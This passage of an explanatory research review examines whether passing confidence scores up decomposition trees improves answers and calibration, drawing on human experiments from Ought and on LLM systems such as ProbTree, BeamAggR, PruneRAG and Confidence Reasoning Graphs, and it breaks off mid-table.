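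The shortcut weakened when participants had all four numbers. In Experiment 3B, the less likely cause moved the average estimate by 14 points, when it should have moved it by 21. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a complete set of numbers may let people treat the question as a maths problem instead of relying on their intuitive beliefs. But having all the numbers can't be enough in general, because the men in the urn experiment had them too. The difference may lie in the calculation, since the lake problem calls for a weighted average, while the urn problem requires people to imagine a ball that nobody reported and work out how each urn could have led to the report.

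The same three researchers followed this with eight studies in *Belief Digitization* (2020). Participants again acknowledged that the less plausible hypothesis might be true, but ignored it when they made predictions. In *Belief digitization in economic prediction*, Johnson and Hill found the same bias in forecasts of asset prices.

People in these experiments could state their doubt. In Experiment 3A, they repeated the probabilities of the two causes almost exactly but then failed to use them in the next step. A person at a parent node who sees that station A has probability 0.40 may therefore still look up only the bus to A. It should help more to show them the probability of each final answer given each station, or to have a program add up the results.

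### Do people state better probabilities in parts?

A program can do the adding only if people supply the component probabilities, so the quality of those judgments matters. People who judge the same probability twice often give different numbers. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived an expression for the random error in an assembled probability, based on the characteristics of the judgments that go into it, and compared it with the error in a direct judgment.

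A simple case shows why the answer can go either way. Suppose someone wants the probability that a train will be late and splits the question by whether it snows. They need three numbers: the probability of snow, the probability of a delay if it snows, and the probability of a delay if it doesn't. Let every probability that they state, including a direct one for the delay, have an independent random error of typically 10 points. Write s for the probability of snow and d for the difference that snow makes to the probability of a delay. For small errors, the assembled figure is then typically off by

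10 × √(s² + (1 − s)² + d²) points

If snow has an even chance and changes the probability of a delay by 20 points, the assembled estimate has an error of 7.3 points. This is smaller than the error from asking directly because the errors in the two delay figures partly average out. If snow changes the probability by 80 points, the error is 10.7 points, because a mistake about the chance of snow then has a large effect on the estimate. If snow is also 90 per cent likely, the error rises to 12.1 points, because the estimate depends almost entirely on one of the two delay figures.

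Splitting therefore helps most when the person can judge the parts more consistently than the whole, or when no single part dominates. It does not correct a bias that both delay figures share.

*Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) reports two experiments with graduate business students. The students estimated probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions, both directly and in parts conditioned on a related event. The researchers combined the parts with a formula. They tested reliability by giving the questionnaire again and scored accuracy with a quadratic rule, the family that includes the Brier score. The combined probabilities were more reliable and more accurate than the direct ones.

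This is encouraging for a tree in which people answer the subquestions and a formula combines their answers. It also fits the lake experiments, where people went wrong at the combining step. But these students used a related event to break up a single question and did not pass answers from one person to another, so the result is only indirect evidence about deeper trees.

### What Ought's participants passed to one another

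Ought (2018) began with seven exploratory one-hour experiments over two months, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most of them, participants split up reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college-entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. They exchanged questions and answers, but Ought doesn't mention them attaching a probability or other graded confidence to an answer. The groups finished only a few questions, which Ought blamed on the extra work involved. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one or two hours.

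In a separate experiment, people worked on programming and maths puzzles in a relay, each spending ten minutes and then leaving notes for the next person. They solved 4 of 40 problems. Participants couldn't be confident that the strangers before them hadn't introduced a bug, and sometimes one had. It seemed to help to write tests for the subproblems, so that the next person could check the earlier work instead of trusting it.

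In 2019 Ought changed the task from producing answers to judging them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a design in which a human judge who can read at most 650 characters has to decide which of two experts is giving the honest answer about a music review. Both experts can read the whole review, and one of them is trying to deceive the judge. The judge may ask up to six questions. For each question, a different person judges the experts' two replies in the same way and passes up the chosen reply as a best guess, without a probability.

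One participant, Liam Donovan, devised a strategy called "Malicious Credences", in which the judge asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which aspects of it are likely to mislead. The probabilities come from the experts, one of whom is dishonest, rather than from the judges lower in the tree. Ought considered none of the participants' strategies sufficient on its own and had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. Size was also a problem, as one tree with 42 subquestions and 22 participants ran for more than two months without producing an answer at the root.

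The 2020 experiment on film reviews collected 2,722 graded confidence judgments, but no judge saw anyone else's. Judges of a root claim had to assume that every subclaim was true and then say how probable that made the root claim, so their answers left out any doubt about the subclaims. Ought then used thresholds to reject any argument with a weak step. The experiment therefore tested whether people can spot a bad step, not whether they can carry doubt from one step to the next.

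Arguments helped judges tell some true claims from false ones. When judges saw only the claim, their median judgment was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. With the best settings for arguments that had subclaims, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, so the result probably overstates how well the method works. Under those settings, the method rejected an argument if almost any judge gave any step less than 23 per cent. Averaging the judgments would have let more false claims through, because the average for most steps was above 50 per cent even when the claim was false.

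Many of the mistakes happened because the judges didn't have all the evidence. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made the claim look likely, but the full review mentioned that one was a college graduate. With a different cut-off, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those the judges didn't notice that evidence was missing. A judge who gives such a step 70 per cent may be reasoning well from the quotations, but passing that figure up the tree would still distort the answer at the root.

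Judges of the root claim were asked to assume the subclaims were true, so the judges' probability for it could instead have been multiplied by the probability that all the subclaims hold. Four independent steps at 0.6 would then give 0.13, whereas a threshold of 50 per cent accepts all four. Ought published its judgments, so other researchers can test multiplication on the same arguments. According to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, Ought stopped its experiments on judging arguments step by step at the end of 2019 and turned to building Elicit, a tool that at the time helped forecasters work with probabilities.

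## Do question-answering trees give better answers when confidence is passed up?

While Ought ran its experiments with people, other researchers built question-answering programs on a similar plan. In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) worked with HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One model split a question such as "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?" into two subquestions, and another answered them. A final model then took as input the original question, the paragraphs, the subquestions and the sentence containing each subanswer, but not the answering model's confidence.

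The standard score for such systems is F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding subquestions and subanswers raised F1 from 77.0 to 80.1. Perez and colleagues also found that final answers were more accurate when the answering model gave its subanswers a higher probability. They suggest that low confidence can indicate a badly formed subquestion or a wrong subanswer.

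This correlation doesn't show that passing the confidence up would have helped. A hard question could lower both the confidence and the final accuracy, and the final model could already check the paragraphs. Replacing the answering model with a much weaker one, with an F1 of 56.3 on HotpotQA instead of 66.7, lowered the final score only from 80.1 to 79.9. Since the final score depended so little on the quality of the subanswers, the final model would probably gain little from knowing which of them to doubt.

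### How ProbTree works

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built ProbTree, which passes a score up the tree, and described it in *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions*. ProbTree ran on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family. One of the paper's example questions is when the religious order that founded Harvard College arrived in the region served by the Rainbow Times, a newspaper.

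1. The language model writes the whole tree of subquestions. Each question has at most three children, and a later child can refer to an earlier answer by a placeholder, as in "When did #1 arrive in #2?"
2. Each split gets a score, which is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of the subquestions as it wrote them.
3. Working up from the leaves, the model answers each question in up to three ways: from its children's answers, from retrieved text, and from memory. A leaf has no children, so it has only two candidates.
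4. The model writes a short explanation with each candidate. The average log probability of the explanation's tokens is the explanation's score. For the candidates from text and memory, this is the only score.
5. A candidate based on n children gets the average of n + 2 scores:

   score = (split's score + sum of the children's scores + explanation's score) / (n + 2)

6. The candidate with the highest score becomes the node's answer, and the answer and its score go up to the parent.

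In the example, retrieved text misled the model into answering "John Harvard" when asked who founded the college. The answer from memory, "Massachusetts General Court", was correct and had a higher score. For the date of the Puritans' arrival, memory gave 1620 and the text gave 1630. Here, 1630 was correct and had the higher score.

### What the score measures

Undoing the logarithm in the root's score gives a typical probability per token, which depends on how predictable the wording is. This is not the probability that the root's answer is right, despite the word "probabilistic" in the title. In a pilot study on 500 HotpotQA questions, fully correct answers had an average score of −0.109, or about 0.90 per token, and completely wrong ones averaged −0.176, or about 0.84. Right answers score higher on average, but treating these numbers as the probability of being right would give the typical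 wrong answer an 84 per cent chance.

Because the parent's score is an average, it doesn't necessarily fall as the number of parts grows. Uncertainty in a child's answer also has less effect further up the tree. With two children per node, each child accounts for a quarter of a node's score and each grandchild for a sixteenth.

This can affect which answer wins. Suppose two children each have a score corresponding to 0.80, and the split and the explanation each have 0.98. The candidate based on the children then gets 0.89 and beats a candidate from retrieved text with 0.85. If the children's figures were real, independent probabilities, the chance of both being right would be only 0.64, so the text would usually be the better choice. (Keeping the highest score at every node adds the upward bias described earlier.)

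Each child passes up only its best guess, and the parent's prompt presents it as fact, for example that the Puritans founded Harvard College. The score affects only the later choice among the parent's candidate answers.

### Which tests bear on the choice by confidence

Cao and colleagues tested ProbTree on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four steps. The best rival method they ran under the same conditions scored 60.2, 66.6 and 34.2 respectively. The table gives the F1 of the full method and of versions with one change each.

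| Version | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.1 | 41.5 | 71.8 |
| Random choice among the candidates | 53.2 | 25.0 | 52.0 |
| Vote over 9 samples | 62.4 | 38.4 | 68.8 |
| Vote over 15 samples | 63.0 | 40.7 | 70.1 |
| No candidates from memory | 63.6 | 38.4 | 70.4 |
| No candidates from retrieved text | 46.3 | 23.2 | 42.3 |
| No candidates from children | 63.9 | 34.8 | 65.1 |
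| Split's score left out | 63.9 | 41.3 | 71.6 |

The HotpotQA figure of 64.1 includes a snippet from a web search for each leaf. Without it, the full method scored 62.6.

Choosing by score is clearly better than choosing at random, but random choice is a weak baseline because it often picks an answer from memory. The version without retrieved text shows how poor those answers are. The version without memory is a more informative comparison because each leaf has only one candidate answer, so there is no choice to make. It still came within 0.5 points of the full method on HotpotQA, 1.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 3.1 on MuSiQue.

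Above the leaves, the full method chose the candidate based on the children's answers 60 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the question set. A fixed rule that always used text at the leaves and the children's answers everywhere else would therefore have made many of the same choices, but Cao and colleagues didn't test one.

Voting is a stronger baseline because it uses another kind of confidence, agreement among samples. ProbTree beat the vote over 15 samples by 0.8 to 1.7 points, or 4 to 9 questions out of 500. The lead is narrow, but ProbTree uses only one sample for each way of answering, while the vote uses five.

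The pilot study also found that the advantage depends on how confidence is measured. The model answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the most confident answer. On HotpotQA, measuring confidence by the explanation's tokens gave an F1 of 47.8, compared with 47.1 for the plain method, which doesn't choose among answers. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 44.5, and using only the answer's tokens gave 43.7, both worse than the plain method.

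No version in the table leaves out only the children's scores, so the effect of passing scores up can't be isolated. The nearest test removes only the split's score, and performance fell by 0.2 points on each set, the equivalent of one question in 500. ProbTree's results support using confidence to choose among answers to the same question, but they don't show that passing the children's confidence up improves the parent's answer.

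Cao and colleagues also sorted 50 errors from each set by cause. They attributed 16 per cent of the errors on HotpotQA, 6 per cent on MuSiQue and 10 per cent on 2WikiMultiHopQA to inaccurate confidence, meaning that a correct candidate existed but didn't have the highest score. They call these percentages small, but the totals include errors they attribute to the test itself, such as when the system gave a valid alternative name missing from the reference answer. Those make up more than half of the 150 errors. Of the 65 that were the system's own, 16, or about a quarter, came from inaccurate confidence.

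### Passing several answers

An earlier system from the same group, described in *Reasoning over Hierarchical Question Decomposition Tree for Explainable Question Answering* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023), passes a list of scored answers up from each node. When a later subquestion depends on earlier ones, the system tries every combination of their listed answers. It then averages the scores instead of multiplying them, because products would shrink at every level. If several combinations lead to the same answer, it keeps only the highest score.

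That last rule loses much of the benefit of passing a list. In the station example, bus X would get the average of 0.40 and 1, which is 0.70. Bus Y would get 0.675 through station B and 0.625 through station C. Since the system doesn't add the two routes together, it would still pick X, the wrong bus. Zhang and colleagues report large gains over earlier methods, but they didn't test a version without the scores.

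*BeamAggR* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does add the routes together. It answers each leaf in four ways: from memory, from background text the model writes, from Wikipedia and from a web search. It then takes a vote among the answers and turns the votes into probabilities. For each parent, the system takes the k most likely answers from each child, answers the parent question once for each combination, and marginalises over the combinations, treating the children as independent. If all three stations were on the list, it would choose bus Y.

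The vote is only a rough source of probabilities. The formula raises e to the power of each answer's vote count divided by a fixed temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one answer gets three votes and another gets one, a temperature of 1 gives the leader 0.88 and a temperature of 2 gives it 0.73, while its share of the votes is 0.75. Rescaling over only the k best answers also drops the probability of the others. Chu and colleagues measured only the final answers, so their results don't show whether the system's probabilities are calibrated.

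The most direct test of what a node should pass up the tree used GPT-3.5-turbo and changed only the number of candidates or their weights.

| What each node passes up | 2WikiMultiHopQA (F1) | MuSiQue (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers with probabilities | 71.6 | 36.9 |
| Only the best answer | 70.1 | 36.2 |
| Several answers with equal weights | 67.8 | 35.4 |

Passing up several answers with their probabilities beat passing up only the best answer by 1.5 and 0.7 points. With 500 questions in each set and no margins of error reported, gains this small could be due to chance. The bottom row shows that passing up several answers without their probabilities did worse than passing up only the best one, which suggests that extra candidates hurt unless the parent also receives a measure of how likely each one is.

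One would expect a small gain on these questions, because alternative answers to a subquestion matter mainly when several of them lead to the same final answer. If the question is when a film's director died, each possible director usually leads to a different date, so there are no probabilities to add up. If the question is which of two people is older, many possible birth dates lead to the same answer, so their probabilities can be added.

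The results by question type partly fit this. Compared with ProbTree, which Chu and colleagues reran on the same model, *BeamAggR* scored about 8 points higher on simple comparison questions in both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. But it scored slightly lower, 90.4 against 91.1, on questions that require identifying two people or things before comparing them, where alternatives should matter at least as much. Its lead on MuSiQue grew from 2.1 points for two-step questions to 6.1 for four-step ones, as we would expect if passing alternatives prevents errors from building up. However, *BeamAggR* also combines its sources differently, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from passing several answers and how much from better answers at each node.

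Passing up several candidate answers takes more calls to the model. With two subquestions and three candidates each, the system has to answer nine versions of the parent question, each in four ways. Chu and colleagues also offer a version that needs fewer calls because it passes up only the best answer.

### Confidence as a gate

Other systems use the model's uncertainty to decide what to do next and then discard it. In *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025), the model drafts its next sentence, and the system searches for more documents if the draft's uncertainty is above a threshold. *PruneRAG* (Jiao, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) applies a similar test at every node of a tree.

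1. For each question, the system retrieves five documents, and the model judges whether they are enough to answer it. If so, the model writes an answer.
2. The system averages the log probabilities of the answer's tokens and undoes the logarithm to get a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. If the confidence reaches 0.95, the node keeps the answer and the branch stops there.
4. If it doesn't, or if there was no answer, the model splits the question in two. When it can't split the question, it picks out key names and phrases and retrieves documents about them instead.
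5. The tree has at most three levels. Once it is complete, answers and summaries of evidence go up from the leaves, and each parent combines what it receives.

The tree passes answers up without their confidence, so a parent gets the same input whether an answer barely passed the gate or was almost certain. The gate is also easier for long answers to pass. A one-token answer needs a probability of 0.95, but a ten-token answer can pass with a total probability of only 0.60.

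In one of Jiao and colleagues' examples, the question compares the directors of two films. ProbTree retrieves text that names Norman Walker as the director of one of them but accepts "Terry Jones" as the answer, and the error carries through to the root. PruneRAG rejects the low-confidence answer, generates a new subquestion and gets Norman Walker.

Jiao and colleagues tested PruneRAG with two open models and counted exact matches with the reference answer. With Qwen3-8B, it got 56.6 per cent right on HotpotQA, 41.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 17.6 on MuSiQue. Retrieving documents once and answering directly, without a tree, got 49.0, 23.2 and 10.8 per cent. PruneRAG took 2.3 seconds per question, compared with 0.8 for the direct method and 3.3 for ProbTree. With Llama-3.1-8B, PruneRAG took about 0.5 seconds and ProbTree took 3.8.

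They also removed parts of the system, using Qwen3-8B.

| Version | HotpotQA: exact match / retrievals | 2WikiMultiHopQA: exact match / retrievals | MuSiQue: exact match / retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PruneRAG | 56.6 / 2.0 | 41.2 / 3.4 | 17.6 / 3.3 |
| No confidence check | 53.4 / 1.9 | 39.6 / 3.3 | 16.2 / 3.2 |
| No early answers | 37.8 / 3.3 | 33.2 / 4.4 | 15.0 / 4.8 |

The confidence check added between 1.4 and 3.2 points, or 7 to 16 more correct answers in 500. Jiao and colleagues also credit it with making the system faster, but in the table the full system made slightly more retrievals than the version without the check, as one would expect when the check rejects answers and makes the model try again. The savings come from letting a node answer early, with or without the check.

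Accuracy was highest at a threshold of 0.95, and Jiao and colleagues recommend a value between 0.90 and 0.95. Their scores for 0.95 in this comparison are identical to their main results, so they seem to have compared thresholds on the test questions. That would make the main results look slightly too good.

Bare answers remain common in newer designs. *GRASP* (2026) sends each subquestion to a separate agent, along with the original question and the earlier questions and answers, then combines all the subanswers in a final step. The final prompt of *Hi-Q* (2026) lists the information the system looked for and the answers it found, without a confidence for any of them. The prompt also includes the retrieved documents, so the model can detect a badly supported answer by checking the evidence, but with confidence scores it could check the least certain answers first.

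### ProbTree on other models

Two of these groups reran ProbTree to compare it with their own systems. Each cell in the table gives ProbTree's F1, followed by the F1 of retrieving once with the original question and answering directly. The two scores in a cell can be compared with each other but not with scores from another study, because the studies searched different document collections in different ways.

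| Study and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, text-davinci-003 | 62.6 / 53.2 | 41.5 / 25.7 | 71.8 / 48.1 |
| Chu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.4 / 55.3 | 32.9 / 16.4 | 67.9 / 42.9 |
| Chu and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 50.4 / 43.6 | 27.0 / 11.4 | 59.9 / 36.3 |
| Jiao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 / 55.1 | 17.1 / 11.5 | 32.6 / 29.9 |
| Jiao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 26.4 / 55.6 | 7.6 / 16.4 | 19.2 / 27.6 |

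Chu and colleagues reproduced ProbTree's advantage, but Jiao and colleagues mostly did not. Cao and colleagues had warned that the method needs a well-calibrated model and that only a few models with over 100 billion parameters met its requirements. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because ProbTree did well with Mistral-7B but fell behind direct answering on HotpotQA with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The retrieval set-up may matter more. When Jiao and colleagues changed the program that searches for documents, ProbTree's HotpotQA score with Qwen3-8B rose from 26.4 to 40.3, while direct answering fell slightly.

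Neither group checked whether ProbTree's scores still separated right answers from wrong ones on the newer models, so the failure could have come from the confidence scores, the way questions were split or the retrieval. None of these experiments used a frontier model from 2026. ProbTree would be hard to run on many commercial models because it needs token probabilities, which they often don't provide.

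### Confidence in the final answer

Passing confidence up a tree might improve the probability given for its answer even if the answer stays the same. Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, using a three-stage pipeline instead of a full tree. A planner decides what to look up, an evaluator judges the evidence, and a generator writes the answer. The researchers repeated the planner and evaluator steps ten times each and measured how far the results differed from the output the pipeline used. For the generator, they asked the model whether it was sure and took the probability of a yes.

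They then combined the three figures in a network that counts a run as sound only if all three stages are sound. When the stages are independent, this is the product rule. The table compares the generator's figure alone with the combined figure on 200 questions from each set. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps.

| Questions and model | AUROC: generator / combined | ECE: generator / combined | Brier score: generator / combined |
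|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.25 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.20 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.18 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.37 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.48 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.43 / 0.48 |

Combining the stages improved calibration on HotpotQA, where the models were often wrong, and worsened it on StrategyQA, where they were right more often. The reason is that multiplying can only lower the generator's confidence. Donaldson and colleagues also attribute the difference to how hard the questions were. The better calibration on HotpotQA is therefore weak evidence that the earlier stages carried useful information. Lowering confidence uniformly could not raise AUROC, but the AUROC gains were at most 0.02, too small to be reliable with 200 questions.

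On StrategyQA, the planner's and evaluator's confidence figures had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The network still gave them the same weight as the generator's, and the combined Brier score was 0.48, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Fitting the weights to labelled runs could have removed the influence of the two uninformative stages.

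## Does splitting a claim give a better probability that it is true?

The question-answering systems had to find answers, and their builders mostly measured how many were correct. Often someone already has an answer, such as a statement in a report, a proposed decision or an AI agent's message that it has finished a job, and only needs to know how far to trust it. The simplest approach is to ask a language model for a probability. The alternative is to have the model split the claim and judge the pieces, then use a formula to combine those judgments into a probability.

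### Summing over factors

BIRD, the method Feng and colleagues built for decisions such as where to put a charging station, never prompts the model for the final probability.

1. The language model writes ten sentences for each outcome, describing situations that would make it more likely, and condenses them into factors with possible values. It drops factors that favour neither outcome, such as the colour of the vehicle.
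2. The model decides which outcome each value favours. A value that favours building starts at 0.75, a neutral one at 0.50 and an unfavourable one at 0.25.
3. The model judges 128 random combinations of values in words, from "very unlikely" (scored as 0) to "very likely" (scored as 1). The method then adjusts the starting values until the formula for combining evidence comes close to those judgments.
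4. Given a description of a site, the model decides which values it implies. Those values get probability 1. If the description leaves a factor open, all of its values get equal probability.

The sum over all combinations then gives the answer. One example uses two factors, traffic and power supply, with the starting values unchanged. The road is described as busy (0.75), but the power supply isn't mentioned, so it may be good (0.75) or poor (0.25). A busy road with good power gives 0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.90, and a busy road with poor power gives 0.50. Good and poor power are equally likely, so the probability of building is the average, 0.70.

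If 0.75 was the probability of building when only the traffic is known, adding a factor that nobody knows anything about shouldn't have changed it. It changed because two assumptions conflict. The formula for combining evidence is exact when the factors are independent given the outcome, but BIRD's sum also gives each unknown factor even odds. Under the first assumption, a busy road makes building more likely, which in turn makes good power more likely, so the probability of good power should be 0.625 instead of 0.5. Using 0.625 in the sum gives 0.75 again. With five unknown factors of this kind, BIRD's sum would fall to 0.64. The fitting step partly answers this objection, because it ties the values to judgments of complete combinations, so a value no longer has to be the probability given that factor alone. But the result still depends on giving every unknown factor even odds.

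To test the probabilities, Feng and colleagues took 350 pairs of conditions that favoured the same outcome. People judged which condition in each pair favoured it more, or whether both favoured it equally. The models gave each condition a probability without seeing the other. With Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, BIRD scored an F1 of 0.59, which here is roughly the share of pairs on which it agreed with people. Every method of getting the probability directly from a model scored between 0.23 and 0.31, below the 0.33 from random guessing.

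A score below chance probably reflects ties. People rated only 12 per cent of the pairs as equal, so a model that gives the same round number for both conditions is usually marked wrong. OpenAI's o1, for example, gave four charging sites only two different probabilities. When GPT-4 saw both conditions at once and only had to choose, it scored 0.54. Even using the share of factors that favoured the outcome as the probability scored 0.53. BIRD scored 0.57 without adjusting its starting values. Most of the gain therefore came from listing factors, which produces finer distinctions, and little from the fitting.

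The test measures whether probabilities are in the right order, not whether they are calibrated. A method that gave 0.2 and 0.3 when the true probabilities were 0.7 and 0.8 would pass. Feng and colleagues' claim that BIRD's probabilities are 30 per cent better is therefore only about order. They had tried asking people for absolute probabilities in a pilot, but the seven annotators couldn't agree.

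BIRD had mixed results in choosing the likelier outcome. With Llama-3.1, it scored 1.5 to 1.7 points higher than step-by-step reasoning on all three question sets. With Llama-2, it scored 2.4 points higher on one set but 2.8 and 4.8 points lower on the other two. These figures leave out descriptions that matched none of the factors, for which BIRD has no answer.

### Treating the model's confidence as evidence

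*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relies less on the model's coarse judgments than BIRD does. Its method starts from a statement and grows a tree of logically related claims, some supporting the statement and some contradicting it. Each claim has a hidden truth value, and the model's confidence in the claim is only a noisy sign of that value, much as the colleague's report was a noisy sign of the echo in the pipe scan.

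The method needs two tables. The first gives the probability of each confidence score for true claims and for false ones, and the researchers estimate it from statements they already know to be true or false. The second gives the probability that a child is true when its parent is true, and when its parent is false. The calculation is then Pearl's upward pass.

Suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.95 to 65 per cent of true claims and to 32 per cent of false ones. If a claim starts with even odds of being true, a confidence of 0.95 raises the probability that it is true only to 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.32) = 0.67.

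Now suppose the parent has one child, which must be true if the parent is true and has an even chance of being true if the parent is false. The child's chance of scoring 0.95 is then 0.65 when the parent is true and 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.485 when it is false. If both claims score 0.95, the probability that the parent is true is 0.73. If the child gets any other score, that probability falls to 0.58. A high score for the child raises the parent's probability here because the child is evidence for the parent, not a part of it.

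Hou and colleagues report gains of 3 to 9 per cent over earlier methods in separating true statements from false ones. These gains can't be attributed to splitting alone, because the tree also contains claims that follow from the statement or contradict it. They are also gains in ranking, so they don't show whether the probabilities are well calibrated.

### Scoring an agent's work claim by claim

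King and colleagues did measure calibration, on the claim that an AI agent succeeded at its task, which can be checked. Their Confidence Reasoning Graphs use one record of the agent's run and need no labelled examples. A language model builds the graph and scores it in four steps.

1. *Split.* The model splits "the agent succeeded" into claims that must all hold, and restates general claims in terms of the task. For a bug that makes a loop skip its last item, one branch might be "the reported bug has been resolved", restated as "the modified loop processes every intended index exactly once".
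2. *Attach evidence.* The model lists relevant events from the run and links them to leaves, citing step numbers. Each link has one of three labels. The event supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified, as when the agent gives up on running the project's tests.
3. *Score.* A separate call for each leaf asks for the probability that the claim is true. It includes the leaf's evidence and a shortened record of the run.
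4. *Multiply.* The product of the leaf probabilities is the probability of success.

The agents, which used GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, worked on three benchmarks: harder software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified (900 runs), office workflows from EnterpriseOps-Gym (975) and long tasks from SkillsBench (219). On average they succeeded in 73, 39 and 49 per cent of the runs, respectively. Each cell in the table gives the ECE, calculated over ten groups of equal size, followed by the AUROC.

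| Method and model | SWE-Bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly, Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.18 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.65 |
| Share of ten true-or-false verdicts, Qwen | 0.24 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.45 / 0.60 |
| Token probability of the agent's last action, Qwen | 0.10 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.46 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph, Qwen | 0.09 / 0.57 | 0.13 / 0.62 | 0.11 / 0.65 |
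| Asked directly, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.54 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 / 0.62 | 0.24 / 0.67 | 0.22 / 0.65 |

The graphs were much better calibrated than direct answers from the same model. When King and colleagues resampled the tasks 10,000 times, the Qwen graphs' advantage over every method that asks a model for a judgment held up on all three benchmarks. The graphs' lead over token probabilities was clear only on EnterpriseOps-Gym. A Qwen graph costs 4 to 7 cents per run, and the run itself costs 15 cents to about a dollar.

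Part of the prompt development used other EnterpriseOps-Gym problems, so that benchmark was not entirely new to the method. The gain was nearly as large on SkillsBench, which was entirely new to it.

### Which step does the work

The method changes several things at once. The model reasons about the parts, can refer to a written graph, evaluates each leaf separately and no longer produces the final probability. King and colleagues tested these changes separately on a development set, using Qwen.

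| Version | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt suggests splitting the claim; model states one probability | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Model sees the finished graph; states one probability for the root | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Model scores the leaves; formula multiplies them | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

Showing a model the split barely improved its estimate. Given the full list of conditions and evidence, a model still states a probability that is far too high. Johnson and colleagues found something similar in people, who could state their doubt about a cause but then ignored it in the next step.

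The last row still combines two changes, separate scores and multiplication. A second test isolates the effect of multiplication by applying different rules to the same leaf scores in the same graphs. Each cell again gives the ECE and the AUROC. SWE-Smith is a set of synthetic software bugs.

| Rule | EnterpriseOps-Gym (192 runs) | SWE-Smith (187 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.59 / 0.51 | 0.29 / 0.54 |
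| Arithmetic mean | 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.25 / 0.57 |
| Geometric mean, applied at each node | 0.46 / 0.71 | 0.25 / 0.57 |
| Geometric mean over all leaves | 0.45 / 0.72 | 0.25 / 0.57 |
| Minimum (upper Fréchet bound) | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.20 / 0.56 |
| Hou and colleagues' tree model, fitted to labelled data | 0.25 / 0.66 | 0.07 / 0.57 |
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0.22 / 0.64 | 0.14 / 0.55 |
| Product | 0.13 / 0.67 | 0.11 / 0.55 |

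Scoring the leaves separately can't explain the improvement by itself, because averaging those scores still gives a calibration error of 0.51 on the office tasks. The rule for combining the scores matters more. Multiplying them gave the lowest error of any rule that needs no labels, on both the office tasks and SWE-Smith. The fitted tree model, which needs labels, did better than multiplying on SWE-Smith but much worse on the office tasks.

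The methods come out in a different order when judged on how well they rank runs. On the office tasks, the minimum and the geometric mean over all leaves scored 0.72, while the product scored 0.67. Someone who only wants to know which runs to check first might do better with the lowest leaf probability.

Other designs still average the scores of individual claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that splits a model's response into claims of at most 15 words, scores each one, corrects the scores with labelled data and takes their mean, or sometimes their minimum. A mean is reasonable for a list of separate facts, because it estimates the fraction that are right, but not for an agent's task that fails if any one requirement is not met.

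### Does multiplication just pull the numbers down?

Qwen's direct estimates were too high, and the product of probabilities below 1 is always lower than the smallest of them. The product might therefore be well calibrated partly because it lowers overconfident leaf estimates by about the right amount. King and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and their data can't settle it because the benchmarks label whole runs, not separate claims. But several of their results suggest it.

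On the office tasks, the calibration error falls as the rules get stricter, from the maximum through the means and the minimum to the product. It rises again for the lower Fréchet bound, which is never higher than the product. The AUROC does not follow this pattern. These results are what one would expect if the rules differ mainly in how much they lower the resulting probability.

The average confidence also depends heavily on which model does the scoring.

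| | SWE-Bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
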